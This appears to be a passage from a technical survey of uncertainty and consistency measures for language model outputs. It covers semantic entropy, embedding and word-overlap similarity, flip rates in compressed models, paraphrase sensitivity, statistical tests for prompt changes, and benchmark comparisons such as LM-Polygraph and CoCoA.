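If the two right answers have a cosine of 0.8 and the wrong one has a cosine of 0.7 with $a$, the loss is 0.1. The loss is zero when the gap between the two cosines is at least 0.2. All three answers are about the same topic, so the encoder can't reduce the loss by recognizing the topic and has to use the words that give the answer. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes a similar remedy for negation, using contrasting sentences written by a language model.

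Hoche and colleagues evaluated the encoder on three text models (Qwen2.5-7B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B) and three models that answer questions about images. Each model answered questions from three datasets, with 20 samples per question at temperature 1. They put the new encoder into seven existing uncertainty scores, and AUROC improved in 120 of 126 comparisons. Three of the six exceptions occurred on HotpotQA with a score that uses token probabilities from a single answer. The best version averaged an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing score. Comparing the answers took 0.03 seconds per question, while an entailment model took more than a second.

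Most of the gain from training came from using wrong answers to the same question. With the same aggregator, average AUROC was 0.679 before training, 0.705 when the wrong answers came from other questions, and 0.759 with the full method. Training only on pairs of right answers reduced it to 0.650. Removing the question from the encoder's input lowered AUROC by only 0.017. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) similarly reports that an entailment model without the question grouped answers about as well as a language model given the question.

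The main reservation is that the encoder requires labels for whether answers are correct, which the existing scores do not, although it doesn't require labels for whether two answers mean the same thing. The method also assumes that all correct answers to a question are equivalent, which is false for "Name a moon of Jupiter", where "Io" and "Europa" are both correct.

Two wrong answers never form a matching pair in training. If the encoder had learned to place right answers close together and wrong ones far apart, AUROC would rise without the encoder measuring agreement any better. Hoche and colleagues argue that this doesn't happen. In their example, two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France have a cosine similarity of 0.980, compared with 0.975 for two naming Paris. One example is weak evidence, and it would be easy to test many pairs of answers that repeat the same error.

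The entailment baseline was also unusually weak. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TriviaQA and 0.49 on WebQuestions, whereas in other experiments with models of this size it is often about 0.8 on TriviaQA. The prompts set no limit on the length or form of the answers, and entailment models handle such unconstrained answers badly. The gain over the entailment baseline would probably be smaller with short answers.

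### Does the comparison function matter more than the aggregator?

Hoche and colleagues conclude that the comparison function is what limits these methods. They acknowledge that Farquhar and colleagues had found little improvement from switching between existing ones, and explain this by saying that none of them suits the task. Their own average AUROCs allow a comparison of the two effects:

| Comparison function | Count-based semantic entropy | Heat kernel | Von Neumann entropy of cosines |
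|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.61 | 0.68 | – |
| Hidden states | – | – | 0.64 |
| Outside encoder | – | – | 0.68 |
| Trained encoder | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With the entailment model, changing only the aggregator from hard groups to the heat kernel adds 0.07, almost as much as the 0.08 from replacing the outside encoder with the trained one. The aggregator therefore matters when the comparisons are poor. It matters less with the trained encoder, where the gap between hard groups and the best aggregator is 0.035. Most of that gap comes from the cosine threshold for putting two answers in the same group, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts the count-based score to 0.75. A graded aggregator plausibly compensates for some comparison errors, so it helps less when the comparisons are good.

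The table is consistent with the earlier finding, since the best scores with an entailment model and with an ordinary encoder are both 0.68. But these averages can hide large differences in opposite directions. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) compares two versions of semantic entropy, one that groups answers by entailment and one that groups them by cosine similarity, on Gemma-2-9B with 16 samples per question. Entailment did better on CoQA (0.709 against 0.646) and on TriviaQA with a supporting passage (0.811 against 0.736). Without the passage, the two were equal. Cosine scored 0.10 and 0.13 higher on two multiple-choice datasets, although the entropy of the first answer token scored higher than both versions there.

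*Clustered Self-Assessment* (2026) also reports that entailment beat three kinds of embedding in most configurations. But some configurations put embeddings at a disadvantage because they fixed the number of groups at two, three or four, even for questions where all the answers agreed.

### When counting shared words works better

Simple word overlap can also beat embeddings. Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBA UQ*, asked Codellama 34B to turn questions into SQL database queries, and counted a query as correct if it returned the right result. They drew 30 samples per question, five at each of six temperatures, and used each query's average similarity to the others as its confidence. AUROC was 0.76 with Jaccard similarity (word overlap) and 0.69 with cosine similarity between Sentence-BERT embeddings, which did no better than a measure designed for SQL.

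One likely reason is that changing a word always lowers Jaccard similarity by a definite amount. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" have a similarity of 3/5 because they share three of five distinct words. But "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" have a similarity of only 1/4, so Jaccard similarity is also affected by differences in form. This should be less of a problem for SQL queries, which are more uniform than ordinary sentences.

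The advantage disappeared when Bhattacharjya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict correctness from the similarities, which gave 0.78 for Jaccard and 0.77 for cosine. The classifier also reduced the calibration error, from 0.557 to 0.091 for cosine and from 0.226 to 0.093 for Jaccard. The cosines therefore contained about as much information about correctness as the Jaccard similarities, but using it required labeled examples, and the raw cosines were much further from the actual chance of being right.

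### Comparing answers by what they imply

Both cosine similarity and grouping by meaning treat the relation between two answers as symmetric. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, propose using logical relations instead. "In 1926" implies "in the 1920s", but not the reverse, and "in 1926" is incompatible with "in 1929". Their method, Logical Graph Uncertainty, first groups equivalent answers and then finds the most specific groups, meaning those that no other group implies. Each of these receives its own probability plus that of everything it implies, and the results are rescaled to sum to 1. The score is the entropy $H$ of this distribution, increased according to the share $d$ of pairs that are incompatible:

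$$U = (1 + d) \, H$$

Suppose a model answers "in 1926" with probability 0.6 and "in the 1920s" with probability 0.4. Semantic entropy is 0.67 nats, but the logical score is zero because the first answer implies the second. If the probabilities are instead 0.3 for "in 1926", 0.3 for "in 1929" and 0.4 for "in the 1920s", each year ends up with half of the total. The entropy is then 0.69 nats, and the logical score is double that, 1.39, because the two years are incompatible.

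The method gets the relations from the same kind of entailment model as before, but keeps one-way entailment and contradiction, which ordinary grouping discards. This should help when answers differ in length, since a long answer that entails a short one no longer counts as a separate meaning.

On Falcon-7B-instruct, AUROC was 0.03 to 0.07 higher than for semantic entropy on four question-answering datasets. It was only 0.002 to 0.020 higher than for the heat-kernel method, well within the margins of error of about 0.05. Across eight models, Dong and colleagues found larger gains over semantic entropy where more questions had answers that implied each other (correlation 0.57).

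This treatment of specific answers can hide uncertainty about details. If nine sampled answers are "in the 1920s" and one is "in 1926", the score is still zero, although the model gave the exact year only once. Someone who needs the year would get no warning that it might be a guess.

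## What do these measures show that accuracy does not?

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions. Model A gives the same answer to each question every time and is right on 70 of them. Model B is always right on 40 questions, and on the other 60 it gives the right answer half the time and one particular wrong answer the other half. B also gets 70 right on average, so the two models have about the same accuracy when each question is answered once. The difference appears in a second run, where A repeats all its answers and B changes about 30 of them. B's score stays about the same because about 15 right answers become wrong and about 15 wrong ones become right.

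Any measure of spread distinguishes the two models without an answer key. The average entropy per question is zero for A and about 0.42 nats for B. If the cosine similarity between B's right and wrong answers is 0.6, the mean pairwise cosine distance is zero for A and about 0.12 for B.

Grading repeated answers against an answer key also reveals the difference between A and B. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, asks each question ten times and reports accuracy and the share of questions a model gets right in all ten runs. On the second measure, A would score 70% and B only about 40%. But this measure misses changes from one wrong answer to another, which a spread measure can detect.

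### Right answers that depend on the wording

A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt can still change its answer when the question is reworded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models with deterministic decoding, so any variation came from the rewording. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. Each had to share less than 80% of its words with the original, and both GPT-4.1-mini and an entailment model had to judge it equivalent. In a check of about 1,250 pairs, people agreed with these judgments 92% to 98% of the time.

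Total accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points, but individual answers changed much more. On MATH-500, a set of math problems, GPT-4o scored 79.2% both with the original wording and with a majority vote over all the wordings, yet the two results differed on 9.7% of the questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.9% both ways, and the results differed on 23.1% of the questions.

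The TruthfulQA figure also counts a switch from a wrong answer to a refusal as a change, because Faghih and colleagues sorted factual answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Such switches must explain most of the instability on SimpleQA, a hard set of factual questions, where Qwen3-1.7B's result changed on 21.8% of questions although it got only about 1% right. Accuracy doesn't measure these switches, but they don't mean that the model is losing correct answers.

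Faghih and colleagues also measured the share of questions that a model gets right under at least one wording. In some cases, this share was 30 percentage points higher than ordinary accuracy. They interpret the gap as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve. Luck is another explanation, because a model that guesses yes or no at random has a 98% chance of being right at least once in six wordings.

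One proposed remedy, having models paraphrase a question before answering it, raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. Judged by accuracy alone, Qwen3-8B improved, from 2.7% to 4.0% correct. But its share of wrong answers also rose, from 48.3% to 76.3%, because it declined to answer much less often.

### Compressed models with the same accuracy

Accuracy can also hide a difference between two versions of a model when newly wrong answers are offset by newly right ones. Developers often compress a model to save memory, for example by quantization, which stores the parameters with fewer bits. They then check that accuracy on standard tests is about the same. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* that this check is too weak. Six quantization methods changed accuracy by 0% to 2%, but up to 13.6% of answers switched between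 right and wrong, which they call *flips*.

The gains and losses nearly cancel, even though a right answer on a four-option test can turn into any of three wrong ones and a wrong answer can become right in only one way. Dutta and colleagues explain this by the margin between the probabilities of a model's two most probable options. For Llama 2 70B Chat on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the average margin was 0.758 when the model was right and 0.434 when it was wrong, so the noise from compression changes wrong answers more easily. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones.

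Suppose the original model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. At these rates, 30 right answers become wrong and about 53 wrong answers change. If a third of those 53 become right, the model gains about 18 right answers. Accuracy falls by only 1.2 percentage points, although 48 answers have switched between right and wrong. Dutta and colleagues found that typically more than a third of the changed wrong answers become right, which makes the net loss even smaller.

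KL divergence is never negative, so changes on different questions can't cancel as they can with accuracy. Dutta and colleagues averaged the KL divergence from the original model's next-token distributions to the compressed model's. On MMLU, this average ranked the compressed models almost exactly as the flip rate did, with a rank correlation of 0.981. Flips also seem to matter for longer answers, since compressed models with many flips did significantly worse than the originals in two-turn conversations scored by GPT-4.

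*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examines how many decisions change at a given KL divergence, using 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. It counts a flip whenever the most likely next token changes, whether or not either token is right. For small changes to one model on one kind of text, the flip rate is roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so four times the divergence means about twice as many flips. This is because a shift of size $\epsilon$ in the logits moves the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to $\epsilon$ but raises the KL divergence in proportion to $\epsilon^2$.

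The ratio of the flip rate to the square root of the average KL divergence ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across models and texts. At an average divergence of 0.01 nats, anywhere from 1.3% to 5.7% of tokens could therefore flip. Most of the variation between kinds of text comes from averaging over tokens before taking the square root. If each of 100 tokens has a divergence of 0.01, the average is 0.01 and the average square root is 0.1. If four tokens have a divergence of 0.25 and the rest have none, the average is still 0.01 but the average square root is only 0.02, so we should expect far fewer flips.

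*Total variation*, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions' probabilities, converts to a flip rate much more directly. It is 0.2 for the distributions $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ and $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$. The median number of flips per unit of total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the copies were between 0.89 and 1.29. Felicio also simulated a reader who compares compression methods reported on different models and texts. When the flip rates differed by at least 10%, the method with more flips had the lower KL divergence in 11% of cases and the lower total variation in 1%. KL divergence therefore works reasonably well for comparing two compressed versions of one model on the same text, but poorly for comparing figures from different reports.

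### Advice and plans

Accuracy is undefined when there is no reference answer, as with advice, opinions and plans, but the spread of sampled outputs can still be measured. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) had five models advise the president of a country in a fictional crisis modeled on a conflict over Taiwan. The models wrote their recommendations freely instead of choosing from a list. Each model went through 20 simulations, with 20 responses sampled at temperature 1 in each, which form 190 pairs per simulation.

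The inconsistency score is one minus BERTScore, averaged over all pairs of sampled outputs. BERTScore matches each word or word piece in one text with the one in the other text that has the highest cosine similarity, then combines these cosines into one number. Shrivastava and colleagues rescaled BERTScore so that identical texts have an inconsistency of 0 and unrelated texts about 1.

To interpret intermediate inconsistency scores, researchers edited answers to TruthfulQA questions in known ways. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average inconsistency of 0.08, reordering words and sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They therefore took scores of 0.25 or more as a sign of at least some difference in meaning.

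All five models had inconsistency scores well above what rewording alone would produce. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent. The recommendations in the example responses had little or nothing in common. But two plans can have a high inconsistency score without conflicting. If one response lists diplomatic steps and another defensive ones, a government could follow both.

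Shrivastava and colleagues also set the temperature to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could cause more inconsistency than sampling did. Those models are now old, but Faghih and colleagues found in 2026 that rewording still changes many answers, even with much stricter checks for the same meaning.

### Do automatic scores match people's judgments?

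Without a reference answer, researchers can't test whether a consistency score predicts errors, but they can check it against people's judgments of whether the answers mean the same thing. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Consistency*, argue that people are the best judges of this, and that consistency is a property in its own right, whether or not it predicts correctness.

They sampled ten answers to each of 100 prompts from three open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Half of the prompts were CoQA questions about a passage, and half were real requests from users of a public chatbot site. In total, 2,976 people rated the similarity of pairs of answers on a six-point scale, with at least five ratings per pair.

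The best automatic score used embeddings from the Universal Sentence Encoder. Its rank correlation with human ratings was 0.75, only slightly above two measures of word overlap (0.74 and 0.73) and BERTScore (0.71). Averaging over all of an answer's pairs raised the best correlation to about 0.8. A combination of 16 measures based on token probabilities and logits did equally well without comparing answers, but Wu and colleagues had fitted it to the human ratings.

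The correlations vary widely between prompts and models, which the averages don't show. For Llama-3.2-3B, the encoder's correlation was 0.91 on CoQA and 0.70 on the real requests. For Mistral-7B, it was only 0.53 and 0.51. Mistral-7B also wrote much longer answers, averaging 49 tokens on CoQA compared with 19 for the other two models, which may partly explain its lower correlations. Automatic scores are therefore least reliable for long answers to open-ended requests, where they would be most useful because accuracy is unavailable.

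### Testing whether a change to the prompt changed the answers

A developer might want to know whether adding "Act as a doctor" to a prompt affects a model's answers. Comparing one answer from before the change with one from after it isn't enough, because two samples can differ by chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose a method called *distribution-based perturbation analysis*, which has four steps:

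1. Sample $k$ answers to the original prompt and $k$ answers to the changed one.
2. Embed the answers and compute two sets of cosine similarities. The first set compares the original answers with each other and shows how much they normally vary. The second compares every original answer with every new one.
3. Treat each set as a distribution over similarity values, and compute the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two. This is the effect size.
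4. Pool all $2k$ answers, split them at random into two groups of $k$ and repeat steps 2 and 3. Do this $B$ times, and count the number of splits $c$ whose effect size is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is $(1 + c)/(1 + B)$.

If changing the prompt makes no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and the real effect size should be typical of those from the random splits. If only 12 of 999 random splits give an effect at least as large, the p-value is 0.013. This is below the usual 5% threshold, so we would reject the idea that the change made no difference.

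Shuffling the answers rather than the similarities is important because one strange answer affects many similarities at once. With $k = 10$, the 45 similarities in the first set and the 100 in the second come from only 20 answers. The same three researchers shuffled the similarities in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), but changed this in the 2025 version because the similarities are correlated.

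Rauba and colleagues tested eight roles on a healthcare question. With GPT-4, none of the four medical roles had a significant effect, while "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a referee for a machine learning conference) did. With Gemma-2-9B, three of the medical roles had significant effects and none of the other roles did. Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama-3.1-8B followed the same pattern as GPT-4. The p-value is necessary because effect sizes around 0.2 can be sampling noise. "Doctor" had an effect size of 0.22 with GPT-4, but the change was not significant.

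A small p-value is evidence that the distribution of answers changed in a way that affects the encoder's vectors. It doesn't show what changed, whether the change matters in practice or whether the new answers are better. A large p-value shows only that the test didn't detect a change. The test may have missed one because there were too few samples, or because the encoder gave nearly the same vector to sentences that name different cities.

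The method can also miss a change in the answers because it never compares the new answers with each other. Suppose a model answers "yes" five times and "no" five times before the prompt is changed, and "yes" ten times after. Among the original answers, 20 of the 45 pairs match (44%). Between the original and new answers, 50 of the 100 pairs match. These rates are close, so the p-value is about 0.65. If the ten "yes" answers had come first, all of the original pairs would have matched, and the p-value would have been about 0.02. The result therefore depends on which prompt counts as the original.

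### Energy distance and harmless rewordings

*Energy distance* includes this missing comparison. For two sets of answers $X$ and $Y$, it is

$$E(X, Y) = 2\,\bar d_{XY} - \bar d_{XX} - \bar d_{YY}$$

where $\bar d_{XY}$ is the average distance between an answer in $X$ and an answer in $Y$, and the other two terms are the average distances within each set, counting self-pairs. If "yes" and "no" have a cosine distance of 0.4, the example gives $2 \times 0.2 - 0.2 - 0 = 0.2$. Shuffling the same 20 answers now gives a p-value of about 0.03, whichever prompt comes first.

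*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) uses energy distance to find which words in a prompt matter, by replacing one word at a time and sampling again. Its code uses cosine distances, so for embeddings of length 1, the energy distance is exactly the squared distance between the average embedding of $X$ and that of $Y$. This version can't detect a change that leaves the average unchanged, such as answers becoming more varied around the same center. The standard version uses Euclidean distances and can detect any difference between two distributions of embeddings, given enough samples.

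The same approach can monitor a model that a company serves over the internet. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) developed related tests for whether a provider has quantized, watermarked, fine-tuned or replaced a model. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) adds up the energy distances over a fixed set of prompts, repeats the test at regular intervals, and accumulates the evidence over time.

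These tests check whether two distributions are exactly equal, which is often too strict a standard for comparing prompts. In *Testing for LLM response differences*, Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether the statistician "RA Fisher" was great, then repeated the question with "R.A. Fisher". The model answered "yes" 87.0% of the time without the periods and 94.8% of the time with them. With enough samples, any test of equality will correctly detect this difference, even though the two questions mean the same thing.

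To address this, they compare a new prompt with a set of harmless rewordings. They estimate the share of "yes" answers for each rewording, and report a change only if the new prompt's share differs from all of them by more than some threshold. For example, if three rewordings give 90%, 93% and 97%, a new prompt with 95% is 2 percentage points from the nearest one, while a prompt with 60% is 30 points away. In their experiment, the test rarely flagged the added periods but still detected a change from "statistician" to "eugenicist".

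So far, this test works only for yes-or-no answers, and its guarantee against false alarms required at least two million sampled answers in the experiment. For free text, Acharyya and colleagues used ordinary energy distance on embedded answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, but this test flagged the added periods too often. An energy-distance test that tolerates harmless rewordings of open-ended prompts would need a different approach, which the researchers leave to future work.

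In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) offer a more practical solution, which is to use the effect of a harmless paraphrase as the baseline. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% figure does not by itself show gender bias.

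They then reexamined an earlier study that had found medical models to be sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They compared each edit with a baseline paraphrase that changed about as many tokens. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at a 5% threshold. The method can find real effects, since it detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

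KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, computed for each question, detected effects much more often than flip rates did. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer doesn't flip, but the KL divergence is about 0.05 nats. Neither divergence shows the direction of the change. An edit that always pushes answers toward "no" and one that pushes them in random directions can have the same average divergence, so Yang and colleagues use a regression to estimate the direction.

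### Questions on which people disagree

When people disagree about an answer, accuracy against the majority label does not show whether a model reproduces the spread of their answers. Suppose three of five people label a comment "amusement" and two label it "annoyance". One model always answers "amusement", and another answers "amusement" 60% of the time and "annoyance" 40%. Both have perfect accuracy if each is scored on its most common answer. If the target is the distribution of human labels, only the second model is right. Its Jensen-Shannon divergence from that distribution is 0, while the first model's is 0.24.

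That figure uses base-2 logarithms, so the maximum is 1 instead of 0.693. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use the same scale in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. They took 2,000 Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 categories, and sampled 40 labels per comment from each of four models, ten at each of four temperatures. They compared these models, which had no special training for the task, with a small RoBERTa classifier trained on comments from the same collection.

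| Model | Mean Jensen-Shannon divergence from human labels | Correlation with human entropy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained for the task | 0.299 | 0.471 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.453 | 0.235 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.558 | 0.228 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.584 | 0.219 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.204 |

The last column is the rank correlation between the entropy of a model's labels and the entropy of people's labels. It is low for the four language models, so the spread of their samples is a poor predictor of which comments people disagree on.

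Some of the divergence is unavoidable with so few labels per comment. If people as a whole are evenly split between two emotions, three annotators can't show an even split, and a perfect model would still have an average divergence of about 0.09. But this can't explain the whole gap, because the four language models often missed the emotion even when it was obvious to people. On comments where all the annotators agreed, these models had divergences of 0.31 to 0.56, compared with 0.10 for RoBERTa.

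Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced the divergence for every model, from 0.547 to 0.454 for Qwen3-8B but only from 0.575 to 0.554 for GPT-5.4-mini. Inoshita and colleagues distinguish the wider spread of answers at a higher temperature from human disagreement, which comes from differences in how people read a text. They use sampling only to estimate the model's distribution. Using human labels to correct the models' typical biases reduced the divergence by up to 14%, but all the models still performed far worse than the trained classifier.

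### Stable answers can be bad

None of these measures shows whether a stable answer is correct. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) gave models eye charts on which every symbol pointed the same way, so a reliable reader should report a single direction for the whole chart. Google's Gemini in fast mode did so in 96% of trials, but its accuracy was only 43.0%. Choosing a model by consistency would have favored one that repeated the same mistake across the whole chart. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) similarly warns that a model can misread a restrictive phrase in a project-management exam the same way on every run.

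These measures are harder to interpret when there are no reference answers. Yang and colleagues point out that their method measures only whether a model is sensitive to a patient's gender, and some diagnoses should depend on gender. In the military simulation, a model that recommended the same reckless attack in the same words 20 times would have an inconsistency score of zero.

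## How well do they separate right answers from wrong ones in different tasks?

The probability a model assigns to its answer can also be used to predict errors. This *sequence probability* is the product of the answer's token probabilities and requires only one answer, whereas the measures of spread in this section require 5 to 30. When a model returns token probabilities, sampling is therefore worth the extra computation only if it predicts errors clearly better. Whether it does depends largely on how long the answers are and how many ways there are to word them.

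### Short factual answers

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) compared the two signals on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small open model, at temperature 0.7. The table gives AUROCs for TriviaQA, SQuAD, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math problems). Stated confidence is a number from 0 to 100 that the model attached to a single answer. Agreement is the average pairwise similarity of five sampled answers. CoCoA, the score described earlier, multiplies dissimilarity by improbability.

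| Dataset | Stated confidence | Agreement | Sequence probability | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| SQuAD | 0.573 | 0.758 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| BoolQ | 0.646 | – | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| GSM8K | 0.548 | – | 0.838 | 0.786 |

Sequence probability did better than agreement on both datasets where the table has both, but the two scores were computed on different sets of answers. On TriviaQA, accuracy was 51% for the answers used to score agreement and 61% for those used to score sequence probability. The SQuAD figure for sequence probability is also based on only about 34 wrong answers out of 310, so even a gap of 0.08 could be chance.

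It is also unclear whether these results are for cosine similarity. Hobelsberger and colleagues describe two ways to compare answers, the cosine between Sentence-BERT embeddings and the probability from an entailment model, but don't state which one the agreement scores use. They write that CoCoA uses the same entailment model as for agreement, so the 0.793 is probably a result for entailment and is weak evidence about embeddings.

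On TriviaQA, where CoCoA has an AUROC of 0.84, keeping only the answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raises accuracy from 61% to 87% but discards almost half of the answers. Stated confidence is far less useful. On GSM8K, it averaged 98.8% although only 65% of the answers were right.

### Do right answers lie closer together?

Measures of spread assume that right answers resemble the other samples more than wrong answers do. Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, turned this assumption into three statements about the answers to one question:

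- A right answer is more similar to the other right answers than a wrong answer is.
- Right answers are more similar to each other than wrong answers are to each other.
- A right answer is more similar to all the other samples, whether right or wrong, than a wrong answer is.

Only the last statement is useful when nobody knows which answers are right, and it is also the most easily made false. Suppose three of ten samples are right and identical. If the seven wrong samples all differ, each right answer matches two of the other nine samples and each wrong answer matches none. If the seven wrong samples are identical, each matches six others while each right answer still matches only two, so the statement is false.

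Xiao and colleagues drew 30 samples per prompt, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They used eight datasets of questions, news summaries and database queries, and mostly measured similarity by word overlap (Jaccard similarity). On average, all three statements held on every dataset. They then split each dataset into groups of questions and ran a significance test on every group. On Natural Questions, with groups of about five questions, the last statement passed in 60% of the groups, whether they used word overlap or cosine similarity. However, these tests pass too easily because they treat all pairs of answers as independent, when the 435 pairs for a question come from only 30 answers.

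Each answer's average similarity to the other samples can also serve as its confidence score. With IBM's Granite 13B, this score had an AUROC of 0.82 on CoQA and 0.80 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.75 and 0.74 for average token probability. With Codellama 34B on Spider, a set of questions to turn into SQL queries, its AUROC was 0.74, compared with 0.62 for average token probability.

Replacing the ordinary average with a geometric or harmonic mean raised the CoQA result to 0.85 and the Spider result to 0.76. Both means are more sensitive to low values. For similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.63, the geometric mean 0.43 and the harmonic mean 0.25. The gain over other spread measures is smaller than it appears in the published comparison. For eccentricity, one of the graph-based scores, the paper lists AUROCs of 0.18, 0.31 and 0.20. Values that far below chance almost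 certainly mean that the ranking was reversed. Correcting it gives 0.82, 0.69 and 0.80, close to the results for the ordinary average.

On TriviaQA, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones better than probability did in one experiment and worse in the other. Differences in design could explain this. Xiao and colleagues used six times as many samples and averaged the log-probability over tokens instead of summing it. Their high temperatures may also have made the task easier, because at a temperature of 1.5, models like these often produce broken text that is both wrong and unlike the other samples. Only 21% of the Spider queries were right, so part of the AUROC may come from recognizing bad samples rather than hard questions.

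Xiao and colleagues found that the assumption held less well for a 33-billion-parameter Deepseek model fine-tuned on Spider's training data than for Codellama, which had only examples in the prompt. They suggest that wrong answers vary less after fine-tuning. If so, training a model for a task can make its remaining errors harder to detect by comparing samples.

### How the length of the answer changes the ranking

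*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, by Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, is the largest comparison of methods. LM-Polygraph is a software library that computes many uncertainty scores under the same conditions. The benchmark reports the *prediction rejection ratio* (PRR), the rejection measure that Malinin and Gales used. Discarding outputs at random gives a PRR of 0, and discarding them in the best possible order gives 1. Unlike AUROC, PRR also works when quality is a matter of degree, as in translation.

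The table pools questions, translations and summaries from two open models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B, and sorts the outputs by length in characters. Degree is the average pairwise similarity from the graph-based methods, computed here with two comparison functions.

| Length in characters | Sequence probability | Mean token entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree, word overlap | Degree, entailment |
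|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.63 |

Sequence probability scores higher for outputs of up to six characters, and the entailment-based degree scores higher for longer ones. The gap is widest between 139 and 210 characters, where the degree scores 0.78 and sequence probability 0.38. This fits the earlier point that the probability of a long text depends heavily on its wording. But the mix of tasks also differs between rows. Outputs of one or two characters are mostly letters from MMLU's multiple-choice questions, so the table can't separate the effect of length from that of the task.

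The column for mean token entropy also applies to KL divergence, because the KL divergence to uniform, averaged over an answer's tokens, ranks a model's answers in exactly the reverse order. Mean token entropy is nearly as good as sequence probability when the answer is a single letter, but it is the weakest of the five scores for longer answers. One reason for this weakness is that a token's entropy includes uncertainty about wording, even when the wording doesn't affect the answer.

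Sampling adds little on multiple-choice questions when the model returns probabilities. These already give the exact probability of each letter, and drawing the letter ten times only estimates the same numbers with noise. In tests of GPT-4o-mini that didn't use probabilities, Vashurin and colleagues found that asking the model for its confidence worked better than comparing samples on MMLU, but worse on CoQA and TriviaQA.

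### Multiplying similarity and probability

Since each signal does well where the other does badly, an obvious step is to combine them. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, score one particular answer $y$ by multiplying its negative log-probability by its average dissimilarity to $M$ sampled answers:

$$U(y) = -\ln p(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\bigl(1 - s(y, y^{(i)})\bigr)$$

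Suppose a model gives an oddly worded answer with a probability of 0.02, but the other samples all mean nearly the same thing, with an average dissimilarity of 0.05. The score is $3.91 \times 0.05 \approx 0.20$. The model's answer to another question has a probability of 0.4, but the average dissimilarity is 0.5, so the score is $0.92 \times 0.5 \approx 0.46$. The first answer is more uncertain by sequence probability alone, but multiplying by dissimilarity reverses the order.

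Adding the two parts instead would give 3.96 and 1.42, which are still in the wrong order because the log-probability is on a much larger scale. This is probably one reason adding usually did worse in the experiments.

The comparison function $s$ was a cross-encoder, a model that reads both answers together and outputs a similarity from 0 to 1, so it is closer in design to an entailment model than to a cosine between separate embeddings. The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B, with samples at temperature 1. The table gives PRRs for the greedy answer, averaged over the three models. These PRRs are not comparable with the ones from LM-Polygraph, because the calculation here stops once half of the outputs have been rejected.

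| Task | Sequence probability | Dissimilarity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (four datasets) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| Translation (two datasets) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
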